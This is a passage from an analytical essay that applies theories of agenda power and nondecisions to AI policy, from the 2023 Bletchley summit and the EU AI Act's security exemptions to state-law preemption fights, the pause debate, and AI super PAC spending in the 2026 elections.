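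The critics were right about the second definition and about Baltimore, but Crenson's study makes it hard to argue that research on nondecisions is impossible. Part of the dispute also came from a misunderstanding. Wolfinger called his opponents "neo-elitists", as if they were claiming that a hidden elite ran every city. According to Stone (2006), they were offering a broad view of how politics works that was neither elitist nor pluralist.

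### A test with four parts

The objections suggest that a claim of suppression is credible only if identifiable people hold a grievance, somebody tried to raise it or clearly would have, an act or rule that a researcher can name blocked it, and somebody gained from the block.

| Part | The mistake it prevents | Gary before 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | Choosing from the endless list of things nobody wants | Air as dirty as East Chicago's, and activists who objected to it |
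| Attempt | Mistaking indifference for suppression | Activists approached the company, and a similar city next door had acted |
| Block | Treating silence as proof of power | None on record: U.S. Steel took no position |
| Gain | Mistaking a crowded calendar for a motive | U.S. Steel put off the cost of cleaner plants |

Gary fails the test because the case includes no block. This is a weakness of the test, since Crenson may have been right about the city. But a claim that people silenced themselves needs different evidence, and if reputation alone counted as a block, every large company would count as blocking every issue all the time.

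The critics' arguments imply that a case is an ordinary decision if officials who could have granted a demand considered and rejected it, however unfair the result. They also imply that someone who gains from a block did not necessarily cause it, though the gain shows where to look for a motive.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

In September 2023, Sunak's government announced that its AI safety summit would deal with frontier AI, chiefly the risks of misuse and loss of control. It wrote that it did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but that existing international processes and each country's own policies were better suited to addressing them.

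On 30 October, two days before the summit began, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British trade unions, organised it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a "missed opportunity". They said it was a closed event that focused too much on remote risks, when people were already losing jobs and being denied loans because of algorithms. The letter is evidence that they had a grievance and tried to get it onto the agenda.

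The published scope and the guest list, which the government controlled, kept the critics' question out of the meeting. Telling critics that their question is fair but belongs in another meeting is a classic use of procedure, and its effect depends on whether another meeting exists. Britain's domestic process was a March 2023 white paper in which ministers proposed no new AI law for the time being. The unions could still respond to it, but ministers had already stated their preference.

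Several parties gained. Ministers avoided an argument about employment law in front of foreign guests. AI companies spent two days discussing the dangers of future models and less time on products already on sale. AI safety advocates saw heads of government discuss their subject. Politico had reported that September that people who shared the advocates' concerns were influencing Sunak's plans, so the advocates' role deserves the same suspicion as the companies'. No published record shows either group asking the government to leave out work or discrimination.

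The block was also only partial. A round table on the first day covered frontier AI's effects on society, including elections, crime and inequality. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, two research groups critical of the summit's focus, both attended. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed mentions fairness, bias and privacy. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked in a London speech the same day whether a faulty algorithm that cuts off an old man's health cover is not "existential for him".

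The invitations are better read as evidence that the block was weak. If we called them co-optation, an invitation and a refusal would both count as proof of a nondecision, which was Wolfinger's complaint about Baltimore.

The letter's case therefore meets the test for the summit's own agenda but not for AI policy as a whole. Five weeks after the summit, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which imposes duties on makers and users of recruitment software. A government is entitled to hold a meeting about one subject, and the two-day summit produced no binding rules. The guest list cannot show whether talk of catastrophe made officials care less about present harms.

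Safety advocates were themselves disadvantaged by a summit agenda in February 2025, when France, hosting the second summit after Bletchley, widened the subject to jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained that the summit had given too little attention to security risks and called it a "missed opportunity", the same phrase the unions had used about Bletchley. The verdict on the French summit should be the same as for Bletchley.

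The British government made a firmer block that same month, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute. The institute's earlier plans had included studying AI's effects on society, but ministers now said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". An instruction to a permanent body with staff and a budget has more effect than the programme of a two-day meeting. It is harder to identify what ministers gained. They may have wanted to please the new American administration, but they said they wanted the institute to concentrate on crime and national security.

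### Armies and intelligence services

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A face-recognition system has to meet the Act's requirements when police use it to find burglars, but not when an intelligence service uses it solely for national security.

The Council of Europe, a body of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that they still respect international law.

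Campaigners often treat these as a single exclusion, but the military and national security parts have different histories.

The exemption for military AI has been in the AI Act since the European Commission's first proposal in April 2021, though there was clearly already a grievance about military AI. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been demanding a ban on weapons that choose their own targets since 2013, and the European Parliament had backed a ban in a 2018 resolution. Parliament passed another resolution on military AI in January 2021, three months before the proposal.

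The EU's governments, however, make defence policy together under a separate part of its treaties, usually by unanimity, and the Commission cannot use a product law to regulate armies. The Council of Europe's barrier is older. Its 1949 founding statute places "matters relating to national defence" outside its scope, and the AI convention only had to repeat that exclusion.

This case passes the test and is close to what Schattschneider had in mind. Governments wrote these rules decades before anyone worried about autonomous weapons, and nobody had to suppress anything in 2021. Defence ministries and their suppliers still gain from the rules. Under Debnam's distinction, the case shows a bias but gives no evidence of covert control.

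Despite this bias, military AI does reach the political agenda in some places. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under a convention whose members proceed by consensus. A single government can therefore hold up a treaty, which favours the governments that want no rule. In December 2023, 152 countries voted in the General Assembly for a resolution expressing concern about such weapons.

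In the AI Act, by contrast, the exemption for national security was an actual decision. The Commission's draft exempted only military systems. The Council, in which national governments sit, added national security to its position in December 2022, while the Parliament's text of June 2023 did not include it. The Council won in the negotiations that followed. Defenders of the exemption cited the treaty clause that makes national security each member state's sole responsibility. But the EU's top court had ruled in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, so the negotiators could have left the exemption out.

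Campaign groups knew what was at stake and argued against the exemption in public. In January 2025 Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, reported on records of closed meetings at which France had insisted on keeping security and defence out. Closed meetings make it harder to see who argued for what, but this was still an ordinary decision, in which the people with the power to decide considered the issue and the campaigners lost.

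The Council of Europe's version falls between the two. Campaign groups had observer status in the committee that negotiated the convention. In January 2023, the news site Euractiv reported that, at the request of the United States, the committee would do its drafting in a smaller group open only to governments that might join the treaty. Campaign groups could still attend the full sessions. This changed the rules about who could attend the drafting, which is the fourth form in *Power and Poverty*, and as a complaint about access it passes the test.

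It is much less clear that the change produced the exemption. Governments disagreed about its wording, and drafts contained rival versions. The campaigners could still object from outside, as their letters show. The exemption may also have been needed to get the United States, Britain and Israel to sign, as all three did on the first day. Governments that wanted to leave their intelligence services unconstrained would probably have insisted on it even with observers present.

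### Barring the states

In 1963 Bachrach and Baratz predicted that when people push a submerged issue into the open, those who benefit from the existing bias will use it directly and consciously. Their example was the demands of Black Americans in the South. The dispute over state AI laws is a much milder instance. While Congress passed no general AI law, state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and opponents responded by trying to take away the states' power to legislate.

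On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The clause put no federal rule in their place, so a tenant or job applicant with a complaint about an algorithm would have had no legislature that could both hear the complaint and act on it. The House never voted on the clause separately. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

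The grievance, the attempt and the gain are all easy to show. Several large technology companies and investors had lobbied for a single national approach. They had a respectable argument, because a small firm may struggle to follow fifty sets of rules, and Congress may lawfully override the states to create one national market. But a ten-year ban on state rules, with no federal standard to replace them, goes well beyond that argument. If the ban had become law, it would have been a textbook nondecision through a change of rules, even though Congress would have voted for the change.

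The clause did not become law. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money so that it could stay in a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a compromise with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The tally exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. The vote still belongs to the first face of power, because it was a recorded decision on a question that everyone understood, and the clause's supporters lost.

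The same idea returned in forms that are harder to classify. That autumn, Republican leaders tried to attach a similar provision to the annual defence bill and gave up. Trump's order of December 2025 then told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it judged too burdensome. The order is a threat of sanctions, the second form of nondecision in *Power and Poverty*. It did not block the best-known state laws, since Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later and SB 53 took effect on schedule.

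A better candidate for a nondecision is Utah's HB 286, a bill by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia that would have required frontier developers to publish plans for safety and for protecting children. Axios reported in February 2026 that the White House had written to a leader of the state's Senate to oppose the bill, which did not pass. If the letter stopped it, all four parts of a nondecision are present: a grievance, a bill to address it, a signed letter, and a group of companies that escaped a duty. But most bills in any legislature fail without a letter from the White House, and Utah legislators may have had their own doubts. Testimony from the senators who declined to advance the bill would be better evidence than anything in the public record so far.

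The federal proposals of 2026 raise a different difficulty, because they would decide some issues and could keep others from being decided. In March, the White House sent Congress recommendations that included overriding state laws it considered undue burdens on AI. The Trahan and Obernolte draft paired its override with federal rules on frontier models, so it gave Congress a real decision to make on severe risks. The draft would also have overridden state laws on other subjects. If Congress overrides those laws without replacing them, people with complaints about those subjects will be in the same position that the 2025 House clause would have put them in.

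Advocates who complain about nondecisions rarely consider that they might benefit from one. If the safety groups had accepted the Trahan and Obernolte draft, they would have won on their own issue at the expense of people with other grievances against AI. Leicht infers that they refused in the hope of a better offer, but some may also have refused out of loyalty to the allies who had helped them defeat the moratorium. So far the draft fails the test for a nondecision, as the moratorium did, because it has not become law and so has blocked nothing.

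## Anticipated reactions: demands that are never made

Crenson thought that people in Gary kept quiet about the smoke because they expected U.S. Steel to react badly. Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, had named this kind of influence the *rule of anticipated reactions* in the late 1930s. People foresee how somebody with power over them would respond, and adjust what they do beforehand. The councillor who left the dust limit in a drawer may have been doing this.

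Charles Lindblom, a political scientist and economist at Yale, made a related argument about business in *Politics and Markets* (1977) and in a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*. Governments can't order firms to invest. If a new tax or rule lowers the profit firms expect, some postpone investment, workers lose jobs and voters blame the government. Officials know this, so they avoid such measures. The firms need not intend to punish anyone. Lindblom thought that "simply minding one's own business" was enough to make the system repress change.

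On this argument, a minister who considers limiting AI training runs would expect laboratories to move abroad and share prices to fall, and would drop the idea before anyone lobbies against it. But fear of how business will react does not always prevent regulation. David Vogel, a critic of Lindblom, pointed out that in the 1960s and 1970s Congress passed a series of laws on pollution, product safety and workplace safety over business objections.

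This kind of power is hard to prove, because the minister may simply think that a limit would do no good. Herbert Simon noted in 1953 that Friedrich's rule also reverses the usual order of evidence, since the response comes before the action, and if the response works, the action never happens. A researcher has to show that somebody wanted to make a demand but held back because they expected to lose or be punished. The expectation can be wrong, so a company can have this power merely because people overestimate its influence.

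The best evidence is what people said in private at the time, before they had any reason to explain themselves. The next best is what they said once they had less to lose by speaking, for example after they had left a job.

### The demand to slow down, 2022 to 2024

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared. She was puzzled that people who thought AI might kill everyone gave so little thought to building it more slowly. She listed the objections she knew of, several from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander: a slowdown would mostly restrain careful developers and let reckless ones, or other countries, get ahead; worldwide agreement was too hard to reach; and pushing for slower progress would be "defecting" against AI researchers, whose friendship safety advocates valued and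 needed to get laboratories to take safety seriously.

Only the worry about friendship is clearly a case of anticipated reactions. People who hold the other objections think a slowdown would fail or backfire, so they aren't suppressing a demand. Grace answered those objections by arguing that societies had held back technologies with obvious uses, including human cloning and geoengineering, and that racing makes little sense if the winner may die as well. Her essay is useful evidence because she knew the people involved and wrote before the subject became popular. But she thought the silence was a mistake, and she reported conversations without counting who believed what.

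The open letter of March 2023 publicly demanded a pause in training more powerful AI models. Its first signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though all three signed the extinction statement in May. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. They ran companies that wanted to keep training models, which explains their refusal without Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions.

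Geoffrey Hinton is a better test, because his situation changed. He told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit his job at Google, which he did that spring. He began to warn about AI at once. His earlier silence looks like a case of anticipated reactions, although it may have been loyalty more than fear, since he also said that Google had acted responsibly. Yet he still didn't support the pause, because he thought that if Americans stopped work the Chinese would not. His answer about the pause stayed the same once he was freer to speak, which suggests that he meant it. He did sign the call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, but that was more than two years after he left Google.

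Through 2023 and 2024 the best-funded advocates asked for tests, reports, licences and thresholds. Small groups such as PauseAI, which started in 2023, held protests and demanded a halt, but few of the people who advised governments demanded one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in his October 2023 essay *We're Not Ready* that if it were all up to him, the world would pause now. Since it wasn't, he was unsure about a pause that only some developers joined, and he backed promises by companies to stop if tests revealed dangers they could not contain. He was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and disclosed this.

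Karnofsky's essay is the clearest public record of a leading advocate asking for less than he wanted, but it is weaker evidence of power than it looks. Friedrich's rule covers the expectation of defeat as well as punishment, and almost everyone who bargains asks for less than they want because they expect to lose otherwise. Fear of punishment is stronger evidence of power, because people who fear only defeat lose little by asking.

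Advocates had no obvious reason to fear punishment from the public. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. If advocates feared anyone, it was more likely the laboratories, officials and their own colleagues. Some of those colleagues simply disagreed. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, they were divided on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, although many of them thought extinction possible. They had little reason to flatter an employer in a questionnaire, so the survey supports disagreement, rather than fear, as an explanation for researchers at large. Among the smaller group of professional advocates, both fear of losing allies and honest doubt about whether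 a pause could work seem to have played a part, but nobody has shown how much each contributed.

### Pacing instead of pausing

In 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Two of the chief executives who had not signed the pause letter now publicly backed a slower pace. Part of the change was in the demand itself, since "pacing" is a milder word than "pausing" and commits nobody to stop on a given date.

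Employees were risking less by making demands as their bargaining power grew. Hashim and Irwin report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future, the fund that opposes AI regulation, after a backlash among his own staff. Employees with that much influence have less to fear from signing a letter. Leicht expects many employees of the leading laboratories to become very rich when the companies go public. Wealth would make it easier for them to risk their jobs, but the prospect of it also gives them a reason to keep quiet until they can sell their shares.

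For a chief executive, the main risk of slowing down is that rivals catch up. Asking everyone to slow down together avoids most of that risk, and may even suit a company that is ahead. The summer's break-ins had probably also made it easier to speak out. So Amodei's essay doesn't prove that he wanted to say the same thing in 2023 and held back.

Beliefs were changing too, which would have led to more demands even if they had become no easier to make. Jack Clark said in October that he now thought "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors, was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. In the same week the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that a friend at Anthropic had privately told him to expect AIs to beat humans at AI research within nine months, and had mentioned inside information. Patel thought that people who believed this should publish their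 evidence. Private conversations like this could help show whether people had changed their minds or had just found it easier to speak publicly, but this account is second-hand and comes from one unnamed person. The friend's forecast was also close to Clark's public one, so it gives little reason to think that Anthropic's staff were hiding a much more alarming view.

That August, some politicians were still avoiding the demand for a pause. Axios asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about Senator Bernie Sanders's call to pause AI (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). The teams of Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker cited a bill to make data centres pay their own energy costs, and Senator Chris Murphy's office pointed to a post about his trip to Silicon Valley. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff came closer to answering, saying she was leading a House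 bill for a moratorium on data centres. Van Hollen's and Booker's teams answered a different question from the one they were asked, which is better evidence of avoidance than silence would be. It still doesn't show whether they feared the companies, feared voters, or had no settled view.

### A fund that wanted candidates to worry

Leading the Future is a *super PAC*, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that, with its affiliates, spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Fairshake spent $40 million helping to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least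 $100,000. Doug Calidas, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the newspaper that Democrats and Republicans were "scared" that the AI fund would do the same.

A fund of this kind can use Friedrich's rule on purpose, by spending so much to beat one critic that it won't have to fight the others. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the view that a single new congressman would hardly affect AI law, and that the super PACs on both sides were mainly sending a message to other candidates. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said that Leading the Future had sought to "intimidate" lawmakers into not taking risks on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Calidas and Haworth both oppose the fund, so their statements are better evidence of its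 reputation than of its effect.

The target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. One early advertisement attacked an AI law, but later mailings, text messages and television ads attacked his past work at Palantir, a data company that contracts with the immigration service, because Democratic voters hated Trump's immigration crackdown. In Texas, the fund's Republican arm praised Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs.

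Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that advertisements from both sides often left AI out. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the rival network that favours safety rules, also paid for groups that supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Public First's position was popular, but its consultants still chose other subjects, probably because those moved more votes, which counts against reading the omission as fear. Craig Murphy, a Republican consultant in Texas, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that Leading the Future was trying to help its candidates instead of always talking about its own issue.

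When a fund hides its subject, that also suggests it expects voters to react badly to the subject. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, written for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) calculates that the AI networks put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, and infers that they had noticed how unpopular the technology had become. If he is right, the companies' backers were anticipating the public's reaction, and voters had power over the fund before they had done anything.

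### Did candidates go quiet?

Candidates were not generally silent about AI during the campaign, though Leicht asserts in passing that industry spending "has led candidates away from commenting on AI altogether". MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and early September on advertisements mentioning data centres. That is more than half of what the AI super PACs spent on all subjects by the election. Candidates of both parties were willing to attack the industry on an issue in which it had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

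Some candidates also spoke about the models. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who wanted safety rules as "far from silenced" after the June primaries. Bores lost his primary to Micah Lasher, but Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and then beat his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, although the fund hoped to scare people off such bills.

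A narrower version of Leicht's claim remains possible. Some candidates who would have talked about frontier models may have talked about electricity bills instead, or said nothing about AI, because they had seen what happened to Bores. A simpler explanation is that voters asked about electricity bills. Either explanation would lead to the same speeches, so the speeches alone can't show which is correct.

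Leicht raises the same suspicion about the safety groups. After Trahan and Obernolte presented their draft bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He wonders how many co-sponsors this scared away, and whether a politician with unorthodox ideas about AI safety would now risk airing them. He names nobody the advertisements deterred. The evidence about the safety groups is even weaker than the evidence that Leading the Future silenced candidates, which is itself inconclusive.

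### The money and the results

Published figures for Leading the Future differ by tens of millions of dollars. Koltai puts its network's funding at $125 million. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* cites the committee's federal filing for $75.98 million received by 14 October. That is close to the $75 million that Gage (2026) lists in *The AI factions* from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from Greg and Anna Brockman. The $125 million probably includes pledges, including the $25 million that Brockman withdrew. Most of what the committee paid out went to its own affiliates, so adding up the committees' totals counts some dollars twice.

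Spending on the races themselves is a better measure. Gage puts it at $72.3 million by 6 November, using the newsletter Transformer's tracker of federal filings. Leading the Future and its allies spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million. The industry figure is slightly below the $28.4 million that Hashim and Irwin had already reported for Leading the Future in mid-October, so the two counts must differ somehow. The committees' final reports, due on 3 December, may change the totals.

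The side that wanted regulation therefore spent about 60 per cent more than the side that was said to frighten candidates. It spent more even in the race that made Leading the Future's reputation. Sledge puts the two networks' spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, of which Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him. On those figures, the network supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future by roughly $5 million, but he still lost.

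Public First's funding was also harder to trace than its opponent's. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million on condition that the money not go to elections. By Koltai's figures, the nonprofit passed about $24 million to three super PACs. Unlike them, it can keep its donors' names secret, so if Anthropic's condition held, the $24 million came from donors whom voters could not identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized this secrecy in the spring, when the sum was $5.5 million, and pointed out that Leading the Future disclosed all its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the whole contest as one industry's bid for influence and counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders, including Anthropic.

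The table shows the general-election races that Gage singles out, leaving aside Leading the Future's many wins in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won in Florida | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) lost |
| Public First | Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter and Bob Brooks won | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost; Pete Ricketts won |

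All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network funded them. In Florida, where the networks backed opposing candidates, the Democrat backed by the industry beat the Republican backed by the safety side. The Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* reports that Democrats gained at least 45 House seats and nine in the Senate, and attributes these gains to anger about the economy and Trump. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the table doesn't support that claim.

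A few results are harder to attribute to the wave. Guardrails Alliance, a group funded partly by AI workers and teachers' unions, spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and he lost. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in San Francisco. Leading the Future's successes in the spring primaries are just as hard to interpret. Most were in open contests where it may have picked likely winners, and it spent $877,000 on a Montana primary that its candidate won by 30 points.

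Evidence that could separate fear from indifference exists, though neither Leicht nor the fund's critics offer it. Campaigns keep records of consultants' advice, and a memo telling a candidate to drop AI because of Leading the Future would settle the question for that candidate. A researcher could also compare what the same people said about frontier models before and after the fund launched in August 2025, and check whether retiring members of Congress spoke more freely than those facing voters.

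The fund's defeats offer another way to test whether fear of it kept candidates quiet in 2026. If it did, they should say more about frontier AI now that the fund looks weaker, and if they don't, they probably had little to say. The test is imperfect because further incidents would give politicians other reasons to speak. In November the Democratic National Committee also presented a rule that, according to Libnanews, would require candidates for the 2028 nomination to denounce certain super PAC advertisements in order to join the official debates. That would make attacks like the ones on Bores less frightening, even if Leading the Future had won every race.

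## Shaping what people take the problem to be

A candidate who drops a speech on frontier models because she fears a super PAC still wants to give it. Lukes was more interested in influence that shapes her idea of what is wrong with AI, so that the speech never occurs to her. Most sides in AI policy accuse another side of this kind of influence. Critics of the AI companies think lobbyists have taught officials to see AI as a race. The companies' allies think safety advocates have frightened officials with science fiction. Some critics of both think that talk of extinction has drawn attention away from present harms.

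### Lukes's argument in four steps

*Lukes on power* (2010) describes the puzzle behind the third face of power: people sometimes act willingly in ways that seem to go against their most basic interests. Lukes offered an explanation in 1974.

1. People's wants have causes, and other people are among the causes.
2. If A leads B to want what suits A, then B goes along without any threat, and an observer sees no conflict.
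3. A conflict still exists, though a latent one, if B's *real interests* differ from what B now wants. B's real interests are what B would choose if A had no power over B and B could think the matter through.
4. A researcher can therefore detect A's power by comparing what B wants with what B would want under those conditions, and by showing how A produced the difference.

The fourth step needs evidence about a situation that doesn't exist. Lukes suggested watching what people do when somebody's hold over them weakens. Many members of the lowest Hindu castes, for example, converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism when they could join a religion that promised equality, though outsiders had often assumed that they accepted their rank. Lukes also used Crenson's study of Gary, supposing that people would rather not be poisoned if they could have clean air without losing their jobs, but nobody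 in Gary could promise that they would keep them.

Acceptance can also have other explanations. In the introduction to his second edition, Lukes reproduces the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of reasons why people put up with domination. They may be resisting in ways that outsiders miss, or getting enough in return to make it worthwhile. They may value something else, such as belonging, that ties them to the arrangement. They may not know their own interests, force or habit may keep them in place, or they may lack the means to resist. The quarry families could fit several of these descriptions, but only ignorance of one's own interests is clearly a case of somebody shaping wants.

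### Who decides what is real?

The main objection to the third face of power is a good one. Suppose a woman who lives downwind of the quarry says she is content, and a researcher replies that she would feel differently if the company had no hold on her. If her complaints count as evidence of domination and her contentment counts as evidence of deeper domination, nothing she says can count against the theory. The researcher may also be mistaking their own politics for her real interests.

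The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Lukes quotes, makes a related objection. He thinks a few people can be mistaken about their interests, but a delusion cannot last on a mass scale, so millions of people who live by an idea must be getting something from it. Lukes accepts that this explains much, but not all, of why people consent to capitalism.

The fourth step is even harder in AI policy, because an official who had never heard from a company, an advocate or a critic would probably have no opinion about frontier models. Without OpenAI's briefings, she would have someone else's, so there is no uninfluenced opinion to compare with her actual one.

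Lukes changed his position slightly in 2005. Jules Townshend's review, *Power, A Radical View* (2007), calls him largely unrepentant and identifies one main concession, that the original definition had confused power with its exercise. In the revised account, power is a capacity that someone can have without using. Lukes also came to accept that people have several conflicting interests, so no list of their real interests can be final. Which interests count as real depends on what the researcher is trying to explain, and the researcher has to argue for that choice.

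Dowding (2006), in *Three-Dimensional Power*, defends the idea that people can acquiesce in their own domination, and distinguishes people who dominate others knowingly from those who don't realise they do. Townshend would go further. He asks whether an economic system can have power as well as the people in it, and imagines an employer who sacks a worker and says, perhaps truthfully, that the market left no choice. An AI executive who says that rivals would overtake a company that slowed down is making the same claim.

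The revision makes the theory easier to use on AI policy, because a critic no longer has to say what ministers would want if no one had influenced them. The critic can ask who spread a description of the problem, who repeated it, and which questions it made harder to ask. The answers still won't show that the description was false, or that the people who spread it changed anyone's mind.

### Asking experts and coding the news

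*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, one with a group, about how industry influences AI policy in the United States. The interviews took place in January and February 2024. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, five researchers, and ten representatives of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them European. The study excluded people then working for developers of general-purpose models. Kevin Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways companies can influence policy, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and paying for academic research, and asked which mattered most in AI.

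Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, ahead of direct advocacy (13), influence through academics (10) and control of information (9). Wei and colleagues define agenda-setting much more broadly than Kingdon did, to include stressing some perspectives over others, setting priorities and framing problems in ways that favour the industry. Their definition therefore covers part of the third face as well as the second. One interviewee described workshops at which companies tell policymakers what the main harms are. Another complained that companies like to argue over technical details, which they know better than anyone else. Several worried that companies' own safety policies and voluntary promises would become the starting point for regulation.

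Documents support that last worry in at least one case, since the red-team list in Biden's order follows the companies' July 2023 commitments subject by subject. For most of the other examples, the study relies solely on the interviewees' accounts. They could see companies trying to frame a problem, but not whether an official had changed her mind or had agreed all along. Showing people a table that includes agenda-setting also makes them more likely to mention it. The figure of 15 out of 17 therefore measures how widely a small group of informed outsiders shared a belief about companies, not how much influence the companies had.

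The interviews also covered only industry. A similar table about foundations and safety advocates might have produced an equally high count, and RAND, whose research ethics committee approved the protocol, would have been an obvious subject. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to shut out competitors, which had been Raji's argument against licences.

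Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, "hyping technologies" and retaliation against critics, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 of the articles through their own reading and discussions, and took the other 75 from a Reuters sample built around the British, Korean and French AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They counted 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the articles. In 49 articles they also found a narrative justifying the companies' conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

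Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles in the team's own collection and in 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. The researchers had deliberately filled the pool for the first set with stories about regulation and capture, so only the Reuters figures are much use as evidence about the news in general. The articles were also difficult to code. Two people read each one separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly overlapping ones for 44 and entirely different ones for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, which is a respectable method, but the final count depends heavily on those discussions.

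The larger problem is the word "capture". Wei and colleagues use it in the usual sense, which requires a harmful policy that industry brought about, but Birhane and colleagues count the mechanism whether or not any policy followed. For example, a coder can record a government "adopting industry framing", one of their 27 mechanisms, from an article in which officials repeat the industry's position and play down others, even though the officials might have reached that position themselves. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they end by calling on policymakers to treat corporate influence as an emergency. Their 249 instances from news reports can't support that call by themselves.

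More direct background evidence comes from a study of AI coverage in the New York Times, cited by Birhane and colleagues, which found that 67 per cent of the quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society. Journalists have good reasons to quote the people who build a product, but a reader who learned about AI from those articles would have learned what to worry about mostly from its makers.

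### "Frontier AI"

A policy about frontier AI leads people much more naturally to ask what the next model might do and who is building it than to ask about an old, cheap model that decides who gets housing benefit.

The phrase "frontier AI" entered British policy quickly. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared and four large developers founded the Frontier Model Forum. By September the government had renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and was planning a summit on frontier AI.

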